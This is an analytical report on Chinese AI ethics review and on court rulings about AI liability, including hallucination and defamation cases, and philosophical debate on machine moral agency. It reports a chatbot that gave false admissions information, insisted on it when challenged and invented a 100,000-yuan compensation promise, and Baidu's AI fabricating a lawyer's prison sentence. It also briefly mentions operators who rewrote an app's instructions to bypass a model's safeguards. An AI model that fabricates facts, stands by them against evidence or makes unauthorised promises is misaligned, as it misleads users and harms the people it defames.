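Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, warns in Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* (2026), a set of interviews in China Science Daily, that removing names is often not enough to protect patients' privacy. Someone can combine the remaining details with other data and work out who the patient is.

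The committee must also decide how readily the model should flag patients as urgent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 patients are in real danger. At a sensitive setting, the model flags 499 patients and misses one of the 50. At a stricter setting, it flags 245 and misses five. The sensitive setting misses fewer patients in danger, but it gives priority to about half of all patients, so the sickest may wait longer. Better engineering could improve both options, but somebody would still have to choose between them. A committee that does its job records in its minutes who chose and why.

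Outside experts must then review the model only if it is "highly autonomous". A model that reorders the queue by itself probably is, but if a nurse confirms every ranking, the hospital can argue that it isn't. The paperwork would be in order even though a nurse who confirms 300 rankings in a shift is not much of a safeguard.

Suppose the hospital launches the model and a patient with a low ranking collapses in the waiting room. Good logs would show whether the model got the score wrong or someone ignored a warning. The committee can suspend the project, but it doesn't decide who is liable. Zhang Xin, Party secretary of Xiangya Hospital in Changsha, states the usual position in Zhang Fan's interviews, which is that the doctor makes the final decision and bears the medical responsibility. This division of labour is uncomfortable because the doctor on duty answers for the effects of an alarm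 setting that the committee approved months earlier.

The measures mainly cover research and development, so they don't clearly require a hospital that buys a finished model to hold its own review. But the developer's committee may know nothing about the hospital's staffing or patients. Liu has a similar worry about hospitals that accept each other's reviews of clinical research, because a plan that is safe at a leading hospital may not be safe elsewhere. For risky new procedures, Liu wants every participating hospital to do at least a short review.

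### Can the committees do the job?

One objection is that the committee works for the organisation it judges. If a product is due to launch next month, an employee who votes against it may be passed over in the next promotion round. Some committees may also be partly for show, as the dispute over a member of Megvii's committee suggests.

The measures partly address this. Organisations must give their committees staff, money and the means to work independently, and the 2023 rules require some members from outside the organisation. Outside experts check the riskiest projects. Defenders can add that the company knows its own system best and, because it bears primary responsibility, has a reason to want an honest review. That incentive is strong when a bad system would cost the company a lot, but weaker when the likely fine is small. Service centres are more detached, but one that depends on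 commissions has a reason to please its clients.

Expertise is the more immediate problem. Liu says that committees' competence varies widely and that they should hire independent advisers for subjects their members don't know. The measures allow this, though advisers can't vote. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an industry expert who wants companies and universities to develop better technical tools, such as methods for explaining a model's output. The ministry admits that such tools are scarce.

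Some reviewers already use AI to save time. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, developers launched version 2.0 of Yijian (一鉴), an AI agent that helps with ethics reviews, chiefly of medical AI. The ethicist Wang Guoyu hopes it will also help poorer countries, according to CCTV News's *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026). Using AI in these reviews fits poorly with the idea that moral judgement belongs to people. In Zhang Fan's interviews, Liu Yao, who manages research at a university hospital in Hefei, makes a sensible distinction. Software can detect that the research plan lists 20 patients and the consent form lists 200, but the committee must still judge whether the risk to those patients is acceptable.

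Li Lun of Hunan Normal University has a deeper doubt about relying on review. In the same interviews, Li argues that some risks, such as the opacity of "black box" algorithms, come from the technology itself and not from anyone's bad intentions. A committee can't remove that opacity by reviewing the system. Li therefore wants ethicists and engineers to build moral rules into the system, which might then even act as a kind of moral agent. The ministries' documents don't go that far. But Li still wants ethicists to lead the design of those rules before release, so the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to.

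The measures also don't define "highly autonomous" or say how strong an effect on the emotions has to be. "Human–machine fusion" could mean only brain implants, or it could include AI companions. A company that wants to avoid outside experts will read these terms narrowly. Officials reply that the ministries can update the list as they learn, and in May 2026 the industry ministry announced a pilot to help them do so.

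The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November in provinces that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists discrimination and emotional dependence among the reasons for it. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, provides the fullest English account in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). Each province put forward one or two cities, which were to set up committees and service centres and test the procedure on real projects. The ministry also wanted more than five standards and a database of ethics cases.

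Provincial authorities had to hold at least three expert reviews and use them to improve the list of high-risk projects. Three reviews are not many for working out what "highly autonomous" means in hospitals, factories and cars. At an August press conference with vice-minister Xin Guobin, the ministry said it was organising reviews in several cities, the Beijing News reported. The ministry doesn't seem to have published results yet. The most useful figure would be the number of projects the committees refused or sent back, but SESEC's summary doesn't list it among the pilot's goals, and the measures don't require committees to publish it.

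## The courts' view: liability follows human fault

An ethics committee can suspend a triage model, but the patient who collapsed in the waiting room would have to sue for compensation. A judge would ask whether a person or organisation acted carelessly and whether that carelessness harmed her, which is a narrower question than whether the alarm setting was morally right. Since September 2026, Chinese judges have had national guidance on such cases.

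### The 24 articles

The guidance is the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). In *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao classifies it as a judicial policy document, so it creates no new law.

| Articles | Subject | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Aims and principles | Put people first, support innovation, keep a floor of safety |
| 3–11 | Harm to people | Fault, deepfakes, privacy, training data, chatbot output, injunctions, consumer rights, defective products, vehicles |
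| 12–16 | Intellectual property | Infringement, open-source software, patents, technology contracts, use of data |
| 17–20 | Procedure and crime | Evidence, expert help, fake evidence, crimes committed with AI |
| 21–24 | Work of the courts | Preventing disputes, research, guiding cases, cooperation with other agencies |

Several of these articles give individuals a clearer claim than they had before. Under Article 4, a person can sue someone who uses AI to make a recognisable copy of her face or voice without consent. Close relatives can sue over an unauthorised digital replica of someone who has died. Article 5 covers people who use AI to piece together a stranger's private life from publicly available information. A shopper who loses money because an algorithm set unreasonably different terms for different customers can claim compensation, which partly fills the gap in the 2022 algorithm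 rules.

Article 8 lets judges issue orders before a full trial. China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) gives the example of a woman whose face someone has put into a fake sexual video. If she has evidence that delay would cause harm that is hard to repair, a judge can order the user to stop and the AI provider to help contain the damage.

Companies also get some protection under Article 6. Training a model on personal information that is already lawfully public is generally not an infringement, as long as the use stays within reasonable limits and the person hasn't refused. Uses that significantly affect the person still need any consent the law requires.

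The court did not decide whether copyright can protect AI output, or whether a developer may train a model on other people's works without permission. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told reporters that opinions had differed widely during the drafting.

### How a judge finds fault

Under Article 3, judges start from the existing statutes. If a statute imposes strict liability, as Chinese law does on makers of defective products, they apply it. They also apply presumed fault where a statute provides for it, as in claims over the misuse of personal information. The defendant then loses unless it can prove that it took proper care. Road accidents have their own rules. In all other cases, judges apply the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code.

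To decide whether someone was careless, judges look at the setting in which the AI was used, how autonomous it was, how transparent the technology and the information about it were, and how much harm it could do and to how many people. They also consider what the developer and provider did to prevent the harm, and what was technically possible. For users, judges consider how far they could foresee and control the damage.

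Some of these factors are easy to apply. A wrong dose from a medical app is worse than a wrong date from a homework helper, and a company that skipped a cheap filter its competitors all use will have trouble explaining why. Autonomy is harder to apply, because a provider can argue that a highly autonomous system was out of its control when the harm happened, and the victim can answer that this was a reason for more care before launch. Article 3 doesn't settle that dispute, and it doesn't weight or rank the factors, so two careful judges could reach different results on the same facts.

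### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang, who had a relative applying to university, asked a chatbot about a university's admissions. It gave him wrong information about a campus, stood by it when he objected, and told him he would get 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if the information was wrong. When he pasted in the university's own admissions page, the chatbot conceded and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

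He lost on every point. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (Song Haiyan and Wang Mo, 2026) explains the court's reasoning in detail. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026, but Song and Wang's paper cites a court notice of 29 December 2025 announcing that the judgment had already taken effect.

The court first found that the chatbot could not bind itself by its promise. A promise binds only if it expresses the will of someone the law recognises, and Chinese civil law recognises only natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations.

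The promise did not bind the company either. The court did not accept the chatbot as the company's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had set it up to announce an offer of compensation. Liang also had no reasonable ground to rely on the promise, because such systems are known to be unpredictable.

That seems right for a general chatbot that improvises an offer in the middle of an argument. It is much less obviously right for a shop's own service bot that offers a refund, because the shop put the bot there to handle refunds and customers are meant to rely on what it tells them. The Hangzhou reasoning could allow a different result in that case, because it was based on the lack of evidence that the company had used its program to convey an offer.

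The court then asked whether the company was at fault for the wrong answer. It refused to apply strict product liability, on the ground that a chatbot is a service and has no fixed quality that anyone could inspect. It also worried that strict liability would weigh too heavily on innovation. It then examined three duties:

- to screen out illegal and harmful content, where the standard is strict
- to warn users clearly that answers may be wrong
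- to use the technical measures that are normal in the industry to make answers more reliable

The company had done enough on all three. No rule obliged it to guarantee that every answer was true, and the judges thought checking them all was technically unrealistic. It had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface. It had also completed the filings and security assessments that the regulator required, which helped its case in court.

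The weakness of the third duty is that if a company only has to match the market average, nobody is at fault for a defect that all the products share, such as hallucination. The court did expect more of services that involve life or mental health, such as medical advice, counselling and emotional companionship.

Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reported that the ruling set a precedent. It doesn't bind other courts, but the country's top judges evidently liked it. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reported that the judges' March 2026 annual report to the NPC praised the courts for grasping the "margin for error" in innovation. The judges gave the example of a developer who had exercised due diligence and done the plaintiff no actual harm. They didn't name the case, but the description closely fits Liang's.

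### The lawyer with an invented conviction

In the case against Baidu, by contrast, the court held the platform liable. In September 2024 the Nanjing lawyer Li Xiaoliang searched for his own name and profession in Baidu's app. The AI answer feature replied that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. There was no such judgment. Li sent a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly, but People's Court Daily's *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026) reports that the company did not act.

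Li sued in the Jiangbei New Area court in Nanjing for more than 450,000 yuan. According to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), he also wanted an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months. Baidu argued that it couldn't foresee a hallucination and that the law should treat it as a neutral supplier of technology.

The judges rejected this. They reasoned that a traditional search engine collects other people's pages, whereas this feature had combined text and a photograph into a new statement and displayed it to the public. A company that produces content has a higher duty to check it. They found Baidu at fault, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling on appeal in 2026.

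The judges awarded Li a written apology but no money. They considered that he had submitted no evidence of his losses, that Baidu had since deleted the false answer, and that the technology was young. They chose a written apology over a public one partly to keep the story from spreading further. In September 2026 Li said that he had received the apology and that Baidu's AI now seemed to block his name, according to NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026).

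The two courts reached different results, but neither treated a hallucination as proof of carelessness in itself. Liang was given a wrong fact about a campus, which he could check on the university's website, and it caused him no loss. Li's photograph appeared next to a false criminal record, and he had told the company about it. Zhao Ang's commentary in Workers' Daily, *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026), compares the cases and concludes that the test is whether a provider took as much care as its control over the content allowed.

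Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, interprets the Nanjing case as requiring more of companies. Xu argues that because companies can foresee that a hallucination about crime or private life will do serious damage, they have to build filters and fact checks for those subjects before anyone complains.

### Notice and action

The Supreme People's Court took a more cautious position three months later. Article 7 of its opinion applies a notice-and-action rule to providers. The victim's notice must include initial evidence of the infringement and the victim's real identity. If the provider then doesn't promptly take the necessary measures, such as stopping the model from generating the unlawful content, it is liable for the harm.

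Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained the reasoning in remarks that Cheng Zijiao quotes in a Beijing News commentary, *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026). A model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and what the user types. The provider can't foresee all of this, or review every answer in advance, but it can act once it receives a complaint.

This is hard to reconcile with the regulators' rules. The Cyberspace Administration treats a chatbot's output as the provider's own content, whereas the notice rule comes from Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which covers platforms that carry other people's posts. Jiang Peishan reports in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (People's Court Daily, 2026) that the drafters defended borrowing the rule by arguing that harm by generative AI closely resembles older kinds of online harm. Xu Minchuan thinks the platform rule couldn't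 have protected Baidu, because its AI had made up the falsehood. Xu has the better argument about authorship, since no third party wrote that Li was a convict. The drafters' case is based on what a company can practically know, and it is stronger on that point.

The rule also has an exception for providers that ignore an obvious risk of infringement. Jiang reports that members of the court's adjudication committee, its most senior decision-making body, insisted that companies can't take the profits without the liability, and said that courts might still use Article 1197 of the Civil Code. Under that article, a platform that knows or should know that a user is infringing someone's rights, and does nothing, is liable together with the user. Chinese lawyers call this the red flag rule, because the violation is as visible as a flag. The exception isn't in the opinion's 24 articles, so a judge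 who reads only those could miss it.

### One false answer, before and after a complaint

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that Chen, a court interpreter in Chengdu, went to prison for fraud. The model has found her name in a real judgment and mistaken her for the defendant.

Before Chen complains, Article 7 gives her no claim against the provider, but she can still try to prove fault under Article 3. After Nanjing, she has a decent argument that criminal records are a known danger and that a simple check against the judgment would have caught the mistake. If the company shows that it runs such checks and that this answer slipped through, she will probably lose and receive nothing for any job a client cancelled after reading the answer.

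Now she sends the company a screenshot, a copy of the judgment and proof of her identity. If the company blocks the answer the next day, it is probably not liable. If the chatbot is still calling her a fraudster three weeks later, the company is liable. Article 7 sets no deadline, so courts will have to decide what "promptly" means. It is also unclear which losses count. Under Article 1195, a platform that ignores a notice is liable only for the additional harm caused by its delay, but Article 7 doesn't repeat that limit for content the AI generates by itself.

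Complying is also harder than deleting a post. A model can repeat the same false claim in different words, so blocking one sentence isn't enough. Blocking her name altogether works, but then the chatbot can't recommend her to anyone who needs an interpreter.

Suppose instead that the company's own tests had shown before launch that the system regularly misidentifies lawyers and interpreters as defendants, and the company released it anyway. Chen has sent no notice because she does not know what the chatbot is telling people. The exception for obvious violations should help her. However, Article 1197 was written for a platform whose *user* breaks the law, and here the user only asked a question. The court would have to extend the article by analogy, which the committee's remarks suggest it may do, or find ordinary fault under Article 3.

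### Users who provoke or publish

A user can also cause the harm on purpose. If Chen's rival keeps rewording his prompts until the chatbot calls her a fraudster, Article 7 makes him liable. Once she notifies the provider, it must stop the output and block the prompts that produce it. If it doesn't, she can sue both him and the provider.

Careless users are liable as well. The Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由* (2026) describes a man who asked an AI to write a script about a livestreamer's death. In a video, he read out the AI's claim that the livestreamer's team had pushed him to keep working when his doctor had told him to rest. The user hadn't checked the claim, and the livestreamer's agency sued. He showed the court a screen recording to prove that the AI had written the text. The judges held that anyone who publishes AI output must verify it first, and ordered him to apologise and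 pay part of the agency's claim.

In another case, reported by Workers' Daily, a court in Hangzhou made a blogger pay 30,000 yuan for publishing an AI-written article that contained a made-up corporate link between two companies. One of China's largest internet companies paid nothing in Li's case, although its own AI had produced the hallucination. The comparison is a little unfair because Li proved no losses and the blogger was writing for profit, but a small publisher could still reasonably find the difference odd.

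### Why nobody sues the chatbot

In all these cases the defendant is a person or a company. Wu Shenkuo of Beijing Normal University gave Workers' Daily the standard explanation, that an AI can't bear civil liability because it is not a civil subject. The 2026 opinion takes the same position. Even its patent rules require an inventor to be a human who made a creative contribution.

Legislators could change this. Companies aren't human either, but they can own property, sign contracts and be sued. In 2017, the year the European Parliament floated the idea of "electronic persons", the Chinese legal scholar Yuan Zeng argued that AI should have a limited legal personality. Yuan reasoned that AI can act independently but can bear the consequences only to a limited extent, so it needs special liability rules. The criminal lawyer Liu Xianquan went further and proposed punishing future robots that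 have a will of their own, for example by deleting their data.

The main objection to making AI a legal person is that a chatbot, unlike a company, has no assets to pay damages with. If the Hangzhou chatbot had been a legal person, Liang might have won his 100,000 yuan from a defendant that couldn't pay, while the company that built it argued that it had promised nothing itself. Supporters can reply that the law could require a fund or an insurance policy for each system, but the provider or its customers would end up paying for it. It is simpler to require the provider to insure itself.

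It is also unclear whether the person would be the model, the app or the single conversation, and who made the promise would depend on that choice. Thousands of people use the same model at once, and the next conversation might have produced a denial that any promise was made.

Chinese courts show no interest in holding AI itself liable. On 3 December 2026 an appeal court in Shanghai upheld prison terms, one of four years and one of eighteen months, for two people behind an AI companion app that produced obscene chats, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). They had deliberately rewritten the app's instructions to get round the model's safeguards.

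### Fault, presumed fault or strict liability

With the machine out of the running, legal scholars mostly argue about how easy it should be to win against the company.

Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University defends ordinary fault-based liability. In an interview published as China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), he argues that companies will lose their enthusiasm for innovation if they can be held liable when they have done nothing wrong. In the Chinese version, CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), he says the fear of holding back the industry was the biggest point of contention in the drafting.

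In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026), Zhu Xiaofeng of the Central University of Finance and Economics proposes presuming fault wherever the defendant infringes as a processor of personal information, and requiring the plaintiff to prove fault in other cases. This could help many victims of defamation, since a false criminal record attached to a real name and photograph is also false personal information. Article 3 allows this approach because it keeps presumed fault wherever a statute provides for it. Well-advised plaintiffs will probably plead both defamation and infringement of personal information.

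Zhu's second proposal is to borrow the Civil Code's rule on objects thrown from buildings when nobody can tell whether the provider or the user caused the false output. Under that rule, if a flowerpot hits a pedestrian and nobody can find out who dropped it, the residents who might have done so share the compensation. Applying the rule to AI would compensate the victim, but it would be hard on users. A resident can often show that she was out that day, but a user who typed an innocent question may have no record of it, though the provider probably does.

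Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove fault. The provider can spread the cost of accidents over millions of users through its prices, and a small charge on each subscription is easier to bear than a ruined career. But a chatbot answers questions on every subject, and many of its errors are trivial or come from the user's own prompts. Strict liability would also burden small developers most, as Cheng points out in the Beijing News. It is better suited to serious physical harm than to errors like a wrong campus address.

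Scholars also disagree about damages. Xu Wei of the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law argues in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (2025) that a provider's fault is normally only negligence and that a chatbot's answer often reaches few people, so awards should be low and should usually exclude emotional distress. He would also replace the apology with a correction, which the provider would send to the users who saw the false answer or publish on a special page. This is nearly the opposite of what the Nanjing court ordered, and it seems more useful, because the apology in that case went to Li himself, who already knew that he had never been in prison.

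Scholars have influenced the text of the rules too. A team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has published several versions of a Model AI Law. One clause exempts people from liability if they release code modules as free open-source software and publicly explain what the modules do and their risks. The Supreme People's Court's opinion now has almost the same exemption, which People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) summarises. Shen justifies the exemption on the grounds that such developers earn nothing from the code and can't control what others do with it.

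### Who holds the evidence

Fault liability works only if victims can prove fault, and Cheng sees proving it as the biggest problem in AI disputes. The developer has the algorithm and the platform has the operating data, but the injured person often has neither. Even a good lawyer needs a company's test records to show that it skipped a safety test.

If a party refuses without good reason to produce documents or electronic data it holds, the opinion allows the judge to accept the other side's claim that the material would have hurt that party's case. Under Article 17, judges are to guide the parties through the evidence and bring in technical experts where needed.

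Copyright owners get more help with proof than people defamed by a chatbot. Once an author shows that the AI produced something substantially similar to her work, a developer who denies infringement has to present evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model runs. Li Jian's reason is that the technology is complex and opaque and that outsiders can't get the evidence. That reason applies equally to defamation victims, and it's hard to see why a film studio should need the help more than they do.

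The notice rule makes one kind of proof easier, because a victim can rely on a dated complaint and a later screenshot of the same false statement without understanding the model. But she has to discover the statement first. This is harder with a chatbot than with a newspaper, because only the user sees the chatbot's answer. A client might read it and hire someone else without telling her why.

Li proved fault, but his claim for money failed because he couldn't prove loss. Such loss is hard to prove because people who decide not to hire a lawyer rarely write to tell him why. Xu Wei expects judges to set most awards at their own discretion, since neither the victim's loss nor the company's gain is easy to calculate. The Nanjing judges could have set a modest sum on that basis but chose not to.

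Some scholars see this restraint as a strength. Chen Kun of Nanjing University, quoted in Legal Daily, contrasts it with large awards abroad and argues that it gives Chinese companies room to make mistakes and improve. The Supreme People's Court gives a similar reason for the fault rule, that heavy liability at an early stage could discourage innovation. That is plausible for a start-up with ten employees but much less so for Baidu, and neither the court nor these scholars offer figures on what moderate damages would cost the industry. Li received only a letter after well over a year and a half in dispute with the company.

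## The philosophers' views: can a machine be a moral agent?

Legislators could make a chatbot a legal person, but that would not make it deserve blame. Whether any machine could deserve blame is a question for moral philosophy, and Chinese philosophers disagree about it. Some hold that a machine can only carry out human choices. Others think it can already be a moral agent in a weak sense, or might later become a full one. Still others would rather ask how people and institutions share responsibility.

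### The field in 2020

In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, Zhu (2022) surveyed the earlier debate by searching CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, for articles on "AI ethics" from 2011 to 2020. The search covered only journals in a leading social-science index and found 328 articles. Zhu discarded 66 as irrelevant and coded the other 262 by the issues they raised and the solutions they proposed. An article could count under several headings.

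| Most discussed issues | Articles | Most common proposals | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Structural reform, such as review committees and audits | 73 |
| Equality | 95 | Legislation | 69 |
| Human agency | 88 | Defining values | 64 |
| Responsibility | 58 | Ethical principles | 52 |
| Security | 50 | Accountability systems | 45 |

The heading "human agency" included the question of whether an advanced AI should count as a moral agent, so the topic was fairly popular.

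The table mostly describes 2020, because 289 of the 328 search results date from that year. It may miss authors who wrote about AI "governance" without using the word "ethics". Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences, so the people who build these systems barely appear. The articles mentioned Google's misdeeds 41 times and Baidu's only five. Zhu wonders whether scholars avoided domestic scandals or journals filtered them out.

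Zhu found that scholars who wrote about more advanced AI were sharply divided. Some insisted that humans must stay at the centre of ethics, while others argued that Chinese tradition supports a different relationship with machines. Song Bing, for example, claimed that Confucianism, Buddhism and Daoism all have roots that are not human-centred, and that this makes Chinese people less afraid of AI as a moral agent.

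### The Confucian case for "no"

If Song were right, one would expect Confucians to welcome moral machines, but some of the firmest opposition comes from them.

The central Confucian virtue is *ren* (仁), usually translated as benevolence or humaneness. Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, thought it began as a feeling. Anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm before having time to think. Mencius called such feelings sprouts, which people grow into virtues through years of self-cultivation. Role ethics, a modern reading of Confucianism, adds that what people owe others depends on their relationship to them. A daughter, a doctor and a bus driver who come across the same accident have different duties.

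A car feels no alarm at the child, has no role in a family, and won't later regret what it did. Its engineers can improve its software, but that doesn't amount to the car working on its own character.

*Algorithmic Morality and Moral Decision Making for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a chapter from Xi'an Jiaotong University, argues from this position that driverless vehicles should run only on closed roads built for them, because an automated vehicle can't deal with a moral dilemma in a morally responsible way, however sophisticated it becomes. On all other roads, the chapter argues, a responsible human must stay in control and handle emergencies.

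Closed roads would help because they keep out most pedestrians and cyclists. Many driverless metro lines already work this way. Closed roads wouldn't remove every dilemma, since two vehicles can still collide and maintenance workers can still be on the road.

The requirement for a human driver on other roads is harder to defend. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 25 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver may need to react. Someone who swerves then has hardly exercised a cultivated moral judgement. A driver who has spent an hour watching the car steer itself may react even later.

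The rule could also lead to more deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that supervised cars kill ten people per billion kilometres and driverless ones kill five. Keeping driverless cars off open roads would then mean five more deaths per billion kilometres, in exchange for having a human at the wheel who can answer for each death. A Confucian could say that this matters because a driver can apologise to the family and mourn with them, but the families of the five extra victims seem unlikely to agree.

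The Xi'an Jiaotong chapter's premise that the machine isn't a moral agent seems right for today's cars, but it doesn't follow that each car must have a moral agent in it. Airbags deploy without anyone deciding at the time, and they have killed small children whom a gentler design might have spared. When engineers chose the force and trigger point, they traded some people's safety against others', yet nobody concludes that a person should trigger the airbags instead.

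### One brake failure, three Confucian cars

Other Confucians draw on the same classics but propose a different design for automated cars. Suppose a man is taking his mother to hospital in an automated car when the brakes fail with five pedestrians ahead. The car can swerve into a barrier, which would kill his mother but not him. A utilitarian program, designed to produce the best total outcome and count every life equally, would swerve.

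In *A Confucian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sui and Grève (2024) would let the car favour the mother. The two Peking University philosophers rely on a line in the Confucian classic *Doctrine of the Mean* that makes devotion to family the most important part of *ren*. Mencius asked a rival whether he really believed people could love a neighbour's baby as they love their brother's child. On this account, morality should start from that natural partiality and extend it to the rest of society.

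In their algorithm, everyone involved has a weight between 0 and 1, and the owner can select family members for a higher one. For each possible manoeuvre, the program adds up the weights of the people it would save and picks the manoeuvre with the highest total. In Sui and Grève's example, a relative has a weight of 0.9 and a stranger 0.1:

- Stay on course and save the mother: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9
- Swerve and save the pedestrians: 5 × 0.1 = 0.5

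The car stays on course and the five pedestrians die. With nine pedestrians, the totals would be equal and the program would choose at random. With ten or more, the car would swerve.

Sui and Grève also surveyed 200 people in China. Only 37 percent would buy a car that sacrificed a relative to save five pedestrians. Respondents objected only slightly to such a car on moral grounds, rating its moral acceptability at 3.96 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral.

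An obvious objection is that the pedestrians have families too. Sui and Grève answer that car owners must be willing to accept the algorithm. That is a good commercial argument, but the pedestrians aren't buying the car. Sui and Grève also suggest that relatives might have to agree to protect each other, but the people whose lives count for 0.1 are never asked to agree. Other people's cars would also treat the owner's mother as a stranger when she crosses a street.

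*I Must Have a Steering Wheel in My Automated Car* (2025), a chapter from City University of Hong Kong, proposes programming vehicles differently according to their purpose. A truck carrying goods should swerve into a barrier to protect bystanders, while a full bus should stay on course to protect its passengers. A small car may swerve to spare bystanders, but it must keep a steering wheel so a person can take over and protect family members.

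The son with the steering wheel may kill the same five people as the son with the algorithm, but he does it himself, in a panic, and most people would forgive that fairly easily. The son who sat on the sofa a month earlier and set strangers to 0.1 is harder to forgive, although he had much more time to think.

Harmony (和) is harder to turn into a design than *ren* or roles. In the classics it means a good fit between things that stay different, like the ingredients of a soup. It isn't much help once the brakes have failed, but it could matter earlier, when somebody sets the weights, because a rule each family writes for itself is unlikely to suit everyone who uses the street. A designer who took harmony seriously might have drivers, pedestrians and insurers negotiate one setting for the whole city. But Danit Gal, a UN technology adviser who wrote about Chinese AI ethics for the British foundation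 Nesta, found that harmony had a special place in official discussions but had not yet played a more practical role.

### Machines as weak agents

Liao Beishui, who directs a logic institute at Zhejiang University, thinks engineers should build ethics into machines while leaving responsibility with people. *The Philosophical Foundations, Basic Characteristics and Methods of Machine Ethics* (Liao, 2025), a translation of a 2024 article, distinguishes agency from experience. Agency is the ability to reason, plan and carry out intentions, while experience includes feelings such as fear and pain. Machines have no experience, and they have intentions only in the sense that describing them that way can be useful, as when people say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen.

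Liao therefore calls these machines weak agents. Their choices have moral consequences, but the values behind those choices are human. The machines can't bear responsibility or properly be blamed, so they aren't moral agents in the full sense. Liao and the Xi'an Jiaotong chapter agree on this, but they disagree about whether a machine should face a dilemma without a human at hand.

Liao's best argument is that developers can't foresee every situation. A care robot in someone's home may have to choose between charging its battery to keep working and bringing the patient her medicine. There may be no nurse in the room, and doing nothing is also a choice. It is better for the robot to apply norms that someone has thought about than to do whatever its code happens to produce.

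In Liao's scheme, a norm is a rule that normally holds but can have exceptions. Under one norm, a patient should take her pill when it is due. Under another, she shouldn't take it during an emergency. If the pill is due during an emergency, the program derives two duties that can't both be met and registers a dilemma. It can then rank the norms.

The problem gets harder when the patient, her family and the hospital have different norms. Liao suggests that the program handle this in stages. It first works out what each party's norms imply. If the results clash, it pools all the norms and tries again. If that fails too, it applies higher-level norms that rank the parties themselves. Most of the moral decision lies in this ranking, which a person has to write.

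Culture can affect the ranking. When a patient refuses her medicine, Liao expects a Western design to lean towards respecting her choice and an Eastern one to stress her guardian's duty to know about it. A role ethicist would probably approve of the Eastern design, because a daughter who looks after her mother has a claim to know. But some Chinese mothers have good reasons to keep things from their daughters. A robot that ignored this would be applying a stereotype about Chinese families when it could have asked the patient what she wanted.

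Rules like these are easy to inspect but hard to write. The alternative, training a system on cases people have already judged, handles messy situations better but makes the system's reasons harder to see. Liao wants to combine the two approaches. He is wary of the explanations chatbots give for their own answers, because the model produces them the same way as everything else it writes and has no separate mechanism for checking them. A chatbot's fluent moral argument is therefore poor evidence of how it reached its decision.

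JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher based in the United States, is more willing to call machines moral agents. In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, Liu accepts that robots lack Mencius's sprouts but argues that built-in Confucian codes could still make them moral agents of an artificial kind. Liu judges moral agency by how the robot functions. The disagreement may be partly about words, since a robot built to follow Confucian codes still can't feel ashamed when it breaks one.

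Yue (2026), in *The Preparatory Responsibility in Action Ethics of Autonomous Driving*, defends a middle position without relying on Confucius. Everyday driving needs only the morality of a good driver, such as keeping a safe distance, but brake-failure dilemmas need the "high-order" morality of an ethics expert. Yue thinks people have a duty to prepare algorithms for such dilemmas, and should neither reject them outright nor expect too much of them. Such an algorithm would help to fill responsibility gaps. It can't be blamed itself, so presumably it fills a gap by ensuring that somebody made the decision in advance and can defend it. It seems better to look for responsibility in that earlier decision than in the last 25 metres before a crash.

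### Zeng Yi and the machine with a self

Zeng Yi, a member of the science ministry's AI governance committee, agrees that today's AI has no moral understanding. He thinks later systems might acquire it, and his group is trying to work out how.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, begin with Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Confucian who summed up his teaching on good and evil in four sentences. Applying this teaching to AI, they say that an untrained system contains neither good nor evil, and that training it on human data puts both in. Developers then have people rate its answers so that it learns to tell good from evil. Zeng and colleagues call this approach misleading because, they argue, knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and a machine can think only if it has a sense of self. They support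 the last step with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which they say can't be changed to "you think, therefore you are". People therefore can't give a machine a self by declaring that it thinks.

The paper applies Wang's ideas a bit loosely. Wang believed that knowledge of good and evil is innate in every human mind, whereas a trained model gets whatever knowledge it has from data. This difference supports the paper's low assessment of current AI but makes its optimism about future AI harder to justify.

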